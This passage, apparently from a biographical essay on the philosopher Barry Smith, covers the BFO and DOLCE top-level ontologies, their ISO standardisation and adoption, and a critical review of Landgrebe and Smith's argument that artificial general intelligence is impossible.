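Guarino took a different view in an essay for Cosmos + Taxis' *Barry Smith an sich* (2017), a collection for Smith's sixty-fifth birthday. His group in Italy had developed DOLCE, a rival top-level ontology, at about the same time as BFO. He declined to enter the argument about realism and called himself a pragmatic engineer at heart. He thought an ontology should make explicit what people assume about a subject, even if those assumptions are scientifically inaccurate, and that the best guide to them is how people talk.

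The two approaches give different results for a table. *Foundational ontologies in action* (2022) presents seven top-level ontologies, including these two, each applied by its developers to the same cases. In one case, somebody demolishes a wooden table and the wood survives. In the BFO version by Otte and colleagues, a single thing exists throughout, a portion of wood, which has the function of a table for a while and then loses it. In DOLCE, the table and the wood are two things, and the wood constitutes the table. BFO's account needs fewer entities, but DOLCE's is closer to ordinary speech, in which the table has ceased to exist and the wood hasn't.

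Guarino also doubts that dispositions need their own category. If a crystal is fragile because of its structure, he sees no need to list the fragility too. On this view, Ana's dengue would presumably be only a state of her infected body. The database could still count correctly, since that state also belongs to one patient and lasts for a time, so the dispute matters less in practice than it first appears.

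On other points the two ontologies have moved closer. Early versions of BFO placed objects and processes in alternative descriptions of reality. This puzzled Guarino, because warming has to be the warming of something. He was glad to find that the separation had almost disappeared, and he believed that he and Smith could agree on a common core.

### Standards and users

The International Organization for Standardization eventually included both BFO and DOLCE in its standard for top-level ontologies, ISO/IEC 21838. The first part, which ISO (2021) published in August 2021, lists requirements for any top-level ontology. The second part, which ISO (2021) published on 30 November, describes BFO. In September 2023, ISO (2023) added DOLCE as the third part, and ISO (2023) added TUpper, another of the seven ontologies in the 2022 comparison, as the fourth.

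APA Blog's *Commercializing Ontology* (2026) introduces BFO as "the first piece of philosophy to be declared an international standard". BFO was the first top-level ontology in the ISO series, almost two years ahead of the next. The larger claim depends on what counts as philosophy, and Smith's own writings cast doubt on it. Smith and Ceusters complain that ISO's terminology standards had long contained Eugen Wüster's theory of objects and concepts, sometimes almost word for word, and they call it "International Standard Bad Philosophy". The standard certifies that BFO meets the requirements for a top-level ontology, but DOLCE meets them too, so certification does not settle the argument between the two.

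BFO's most powerful adopter is the American government. By 2010 the US Army was sponsoring research with BFO as part of a federal data-sharing project. The Common Core Ontologies then extended BFO with more specific terms, and *Ontology and Cognitive Outcomes* (2020) notes that the suite covers many defence and intelligence subjects. In January 2024 the chief data officers of the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, together with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, signed a memorandum that made BFO and the Common Core Ontologies the baseline standards for developing formal ontologies in defence and intelligence. The memorandum does not require agencies to rebuild every database.

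In manufacturing, BFO is the top level of the Industrial Ontologies Foundry, which Smith helped to start on the model of the OBO Foundry. Engineers can already exchange designs through a common file format called STEP, but Gambini (2020), in *Ontology meeting seeks to create standards for digital manufacturing*, reports Smith's complaint that it leaves out materials, maintenance, transport and much else. Gambini gives the example of the Airbus A380, whose cables were too short, supposedly because French and German teams used software with conflicting definitions of "hole". The usual explanation is that the teams used incompatible versions of the same design program, a problem that an agreed definition of "hole" would not by itself have fixed.

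Smith told OntoCommons (2022), a European project on industrial data, that after the success of the OBO Foundry "everybody and his brother" wanted an ontology, which led to too many of them. For industry he favours a hub-and-spokes arrangement, in which ontologies near the hub would be free for all to use and companies could keep some of the outlying ones private.

Counts of BFO's users have risen steadily:

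- Smith and Ceusters gave a figure of some 75 projects in the life sciences in 2010, and Smith gave about 100 in an interview the same year.
- Sandra Smith wrote of over 200 groups in Cosmos + Taxis in 2017.
- *Ontology and Cognitive Outcomes* repeats Barry Smith's 2018 figure of some 300 initiatives.
- Otte and colleagues took "over 350" from BFO's website in December 2020.

By 2025 the usual figure for BFO's adoption was over 600. Nearly all these numbers come from BFO's developers or people close to them, and they mix projects, groups and ontologies. They are good evidence that BFO has spread, but not of how many of the ontologies anyone still maintains or uses.

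### The National Center and the Buffalo degrees

Smith founded the National Center for Ontological Research in Buffalo in 2005. He started an annual conference, Ontology for the Intelligence Community, through the center in 2006. The organisers later renamed the conference Semantic Technology for Intelligence, Defense, and Security. Smith also started the International Conference on Biomedical Ontology in 2009.

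The centre now has a non-profit corporation that checks the quality of ontologies and of systems that use them, and issues credentials. Its president is John Beverley, a Buffalo philosopher who co-wrote the BFO paper with the table. A University at Buffalo page that mentions an award Smith won in 2025 names him as the centre's director. Beverley probably runs the corporation while Smith keeps the university post.

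Buffalo's philosophy department has also created a master's degree in applied ontology. By mid-2026 the department had taught one full semester of the programme to 28 students, including working professionals and students joining from abroad. New York State has approved a doctorate as well. Smith told APA Blog that the programme rests on logic, formal ontology and "philosophical exploration", by which he means practice in settling disputes over definitions in other people's fields. In clinical trials, for example, researchers are supposed to record pain, sleep and anxiety in identical ways, but different groups have submitted competing lists of what to record.

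As evidence of demand, Smith cites more than 200 job openings on Google that mention "ontology", many with salaries in the low six figures. This figure should be read with some caution, because companies use the word in several senses. In the same interview, Beverley notes that the software company Palantir describes its products in terms of ontology, though he doesn't think such a platform amounts to an authoritative model of what the data mean.

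In 2006 Smith gave his colleagues a talk called "Why I am no longer a philosopher". He used a picture of a gleaming cruise liner, HMS Ontology, leaving a decrepit harbour in place of an abstract. Twenty years later he admits that ontology has only partly left philosophy. The new degrees belong to a philosophy department, and much of what they teach is recognisably philosophy.

### Honors

Smith is a Distinguished Professor of the State University of New York (SUNY). He won the University of Turin's first Paolo Bozzi Prize in Ontology. *Smith named American College of Medical Informatics fellow* (Donovan, 2014) dates the prize to 2010, while Sandra Smith dates it to 2011. He was also the first philosopher to become a fellow of the American College of Medical Informatics. Sandra Smith dates his election to 2013, and Donovan reports his induction in November 2014. In 2025 he became a fellow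 of the International Association for Ontology and its Applications, and his university gave him an award for mentoring graduate students.

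## How Smith came to write on artificial intelligence

Smith had known AI research since he read Patrick Hayes and visited Padua, but he began to write about its limits only with Jobst Landgrebe. The two had first worked together on health data. In 2011 Landgrebe was co-chair of the vocabulary workgroup at HL7, a standards body that Smith had been criticizing for years. That summer he and Smith examined HL7's new framework for making health systems work together in *The HL7 Approach to Semantic Interoperability* (2011). They concluded that it failed to meet the requirements for such a framework, according to Smith's summary in HL7 Watch, *HL7 and the Services Aware Interoperability Framework* (2011).

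Landgrebe trained as a physician and biochemist. He told Dormehl (*Why AI will never rule the world*, 2022) that his experiments produced so much data that he studied mathematics to interpret it, and that the mathematics never properly fitted the biology. He worked at the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry and then at Göttingen, and in April 2013 he founded Cognotekt, a language technology company, according to CSPI Podcast's *Why the Singularity Might Never Come* (2023). When customers asked him for chatbots, he told them that chatbots wouldn't work because nobody could model a conversation properly. It seemed to him the same problem he had met in biology. Smith told Dormehl that he already had "inklings" of such problems but had never thought them through.

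Landgrebe brought knowledge of the mathematics of living systems and some years of experience selling AI software. Much of the philosophy in their joint work comes from authors Smith had studied for decades, such as Husserl, Reinach and Gibson.

### Two papers on language

Landgrebe and Smith's first paper on AI, *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2019), was about neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune until the outputs match a set of examples. They argued that this method works when people do the same thing over and over, as when they mark emails as spam, but not for predicting the price of oil, because political events have no consistent effect on it.

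Landgrebe and Smith thought that language was also a bad fit. As evidence, they gave Google Translate a German sentence meaning "We ordered Mehl to run", where Mehl is a soldier's surname. "Mehl" also means "flour", and the program translated the sentence as saying that we have ordered flour to run. A German reader knows that armies refer to soldiers by surname alone. They proposed to supply some of this missing knowledge through formal ontologies, which represent objects, processes and attributes directly.

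Part of the diagnosis soon looked dated. In 2019 they wrote that the transformer, a neural network design, loses the relations between the words of a sentence. Four years later, in *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) described the same design as relating positions across a longer text, and called the resulting applications "very impressive". They still denied that the machine understands anything, arguing that sentences have meaning because people use them with intentions, and that a stored text keeps only a trace of those intentions in the pattern of its symbols. That may be right, but a machine could translate perfectly without understanding a word, so the claim that AGI is impossible has to rest on a limit to what machines can do.

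Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued for such a limit in a second paper that year, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, which treated mastery of human dialogue as a necessary condition of AGI. The AGI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel had called it sufficient but not necessary. Landgrebe and Smith replied that even a robot that only moves waste would have to understand a shouted warning, and a program that handles loan applications would have to understand the letters that come with them.

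Understanding depends heavily on context. One of Landgrebe and Smith's examples is "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall". Two British tourists who say this in France may be worrying about when the Somme memorials close. Two truck drivers who say it may be going from Paris, Texas, to Abbeville, Louisiana, and worrying about the traffic. Speakers also change their intentions as they go, in response to a frown or an unexpected answer. Landgrebe and Smith concluded that dialogue varies without limit and that nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine on it. They later added that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy.

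The number of possibilities can't be the only obstacle, though. There are also far more possible games of Go than stars in the galaxy, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that programs play Go better than people do. A learner doesn't need to see every case if the cases have enough in common. The argument therefore holds only if human behaviour lacks the stable patterns that make Go learnable.

### The argument of the book

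Landgrebe and Smith made that claim at length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. The first edition came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT (Hastings 2024, *In Our Own Image*). The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith 2025) keeps the core argument.

They take their definition of intelligence from the German philosopher Max Scheler. An organism behaves intelligently when it responds suitably, suddenly and without trial and error to a situation that is new both to it and to its species. A parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem while looking for food is intelligent in this sense. They define AGI as an AI that is at least as intelligent as human beings, or that copes about as well as human beings do with the problems that arise in their world.

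The argument has four steps:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system while it works normally and becomes a complex one when it gets out of control. Complex systems have a steady flow of energy through them, depend on their context, and evolve, so that even the range of states they can be in changes. Scientists can model parts of them, as weather forecasters do, but not the whole.

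Smith compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. In the University at Buffalo release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), he said that overcoming the barriers to AGI would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of the calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." According to the same release, he and Landgrebe think it is impossible to engineer a machine that would rival even a crow.

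The third step has to cover trained neural networks as well as equations that people write down, because Landgrebe and Smith count both as mathematical models. Engineers use an optimisation procedure to find a network's billions of numbers from data, rather than working them out themselves. So Landgrebe and Smith also need a reason why training can't produce an adequate model.

### The gamble

Their reason is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In a non-ergodic process, the average over time along one history can differ from the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two is

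½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she started with, whichever comes first. That works out at √0.9, or about 0.949, for each round, a loss of about 5%. Over many rounds, nearly everybody has roughly as many wins as losses, so nearly everybody loses. For players who start with $100:

| Rounds | Average over all possible histories | Player with equal wins and losses |
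|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

Engineers tune a machine learning model until it makes few errors on past examples, and they expect it to make few errors on future ones. The mathematics supports this expectation only if past and future examples come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human beings and their surroundings keep producing new distributions, so good results in training don't guarantee good results on future examples.

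The gamble is a poor illustration of this because its rules never change. A program given the results of a thousand rounds could learn both multipliers and the odds, then calculate that a typical player will lose. So a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But then the argument depends on how regular human life is, which the gamble doesn't show.

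The conclusion is also stronger than the premise. A spam filter trained on last year's email is not guaranteed to catch next year's spam, but it may still catch most of it, and engineers can retrain it when it gets worse. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that models must fail when conditions change, but the mathematics they cite shows only that models may fail.

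### Is the brain not a physical system?

The obvious objection is that brains are physical, and computers can simulate physical things. Its strongest version uses a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch, that a universal computer (he had a quantum computer in mind) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could in principle do whatever the brain does.

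Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that even if it is true, a simulation needs the right equations and the starting state. Nobody can measure that state for a brain, because it would include roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly affect them.

That seems right, and it's a good answer to anyone who hopes to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. But Landgrebe and Smith concede that they aren't claiming a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. The barrier is therefore a limit on what people can find out, which is harder to prove than a limit on computation.

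They add that even a perfect simulation of a brain would follow only one of its possible histories and would not predict an open environment. This is much less convincing, because every human being also lives through only one history and can't predict an open environment. If a computer could do what one person's brain does, it would have human intelligence.

### Does a machine have to model a human?

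William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, raised a different objection in the *Cosmos + Taxis* symposium on the book. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he argues that AGI doesn't require a perfect copy of human thinking. People drive imperfectly, so a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than they do, and nobody needs a mathematical proof that it will have none. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

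Rapaport also distinguishes "we do not know how to model complex systems" from "there cannot be any way to model them". He finds plenty of support in the book for the first claim but no proof of the second. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite that result as an example of mathematical impossibility, but they have no comparable proof of their own. They defend their claim that no new mathematics will help partly by appealing to the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

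In their reply they deny that perfection plays any role in the argument. They say that people have no idea how to reproduce even a parrot's intelligence "at any level of exactness", and that human mathematics can capture only regularities. The first point doesn't answer Rapaport, because having no idea how to do something is what he means by not knowing yet. The second is a real argument, but it needs evidence that intelligence depends on something other than regularities too complicated for people to write down, some of which a trained network may find.

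Some defenders of neural networks cite a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They argue that if intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network will reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't show that training will ever find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function, whereas people's responses keep changing. Both objections are correct, so whether training can get close enough has to be tested by experiment.

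In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) challenges them on the argument that people cope with a complex world, but a computer could do so only by modelling that world adequately, so the brain is not a computer. People don't cope if "coping" means doing as well as someone with adequate models would, and if it means anything less, a computer might cope without adequate models too.

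Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument fails but said it was Simon's, not theirs. This reply is a little too easy. They say themselves that the brain responds well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and no brain contains a complete model of the economy or the weather. If brains can do without such models, we need to know why machines can't.

### Why they are not afraid

The book's subtitle is *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. In APA Blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, the authors say their targets include the warning by Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that AI could become "an immortal dictator". They answer that there will be no AGI, and that a machine can't have a will, so it can't have an evil will. Smith called the second point the core argument in his interview with Dormehl. People may still use machines for evil ends, as they use guns.

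Simon had objected that some computers might outdo people at gaining power, whatever the limits on machine intelligence in general. Landgrebe and Smith replied that seeking power requires a will. This is plausible in the ordinary sense of "will", but a machine without one could still be dangerous. A chess program has no desires, yet it takes its opponent's queen because doing so helps it to win. A machine that pursued some larger goal as effectively could do great harm. Rapaport also notes that a machine unable to understand a pun might still "rule the world". So even if AGI is impossible, only some of the fear of AI is misplaced.

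### Predictions and results

Kinsella's *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence* partly transcribes a late 2025 interview in which the host, Adam Haman, asked whether the two were 100% certain. Smith said that this didn't matter, because "you only ever achieve greatness through bravery", and that it would be boring to say "maybe we're wrong". He then predicted that no machine will beat people at poker if the players can see each other. This prediction looks risky, because programs already beat people at poker without seeing them. Such a program could play the same way at a table, without using the other players' faces or revealing anything through its own.

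In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith attack the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies report their models' scores. Their strongest example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith rightly acknowledge that a bad test doesn't prove a lack of ability. Their more important prediction is that better tests, with constantly renewed material kept out of training, will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes.

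Taken literally, this is false, since almost any long question a user types is a new sequence. They presumably mean material that differs in some deeper way from the model's training data.

SWE-bench Pro, a later set of programming problems, uses commercial code that was never public. In their own paper, Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored roughly 23% on it at its release, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They call the contrast striking but note that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the gap. The 23% score is low, but it also counts against their prediction, because the models solved some problems using code that wasn't in their training data.

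Unsolved mathematical problems are a stricter test, because a model can't have been trained on their solutions. But solving one counts less against the claim of impossibility than against the prediction. Smith has long accepted that machines can outdo people in "completely rule-determined confined settings", and he could say that mathematics is one, because the rules that determine whether a proof is right don't change while the mathematician is working.

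Forecasting questions are about the open world of politics and markets, and their answers don't exist when the forecasts are made. A program that forecasts as well as experts therefore succeeds in the kind of environment where Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail. But putting a probability on an election result doesn't require the quick responses to people that they emphasise, such as a witty answer to a heckler.

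No test of this kind could settle whether AGI is possible. A machine can succeed at mathematics and forecasting and still lack general intelligence, and repeated failures would not prove that every later machine must fail. Go programs trailed the best players for decades before they overtook them. Landgrebe and Smith risk calling each new success "narrow" after the event. They did this with ChatGPT, arguing that it could respond only to prompts about its training material. Their 2026 prediction is better because it can turn out wrong, though they would need to say in advance how new the material has to be.

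### Language models and ontologies

Smith and Landgrebe call language models very effective in software engineering, provided that someone carefully reviews the output. In his 2026 interview with APA Blog, Smith said that statistical systems can produce useful outputs but don't by themselves explain what kinds of things a subject contains, how those things are related or which inferences are justified. He thinks that for this "one needs an explicit semantic framework", which an ontology provides.

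His colleague John Beverley gave the practical reason in the same interview. A language model may match two datasets that are only superficially similar, and its output will read just as well as a correct answer. Beverley uses AI tools to suggest terms and draft definitions, but he wants people to check the drafts for errors such as confusing a plan with its execution.

This case for ontologies is stronger than the case against AGI and doesn't depend on it. Hospitals full of intelligent doctors still produce records that nobody can combine, and replacing the doctors with equally intelligent machines would not solve the problem. A better language model might write most of an ontology, but the hospitals would still have to agree to use the same one.
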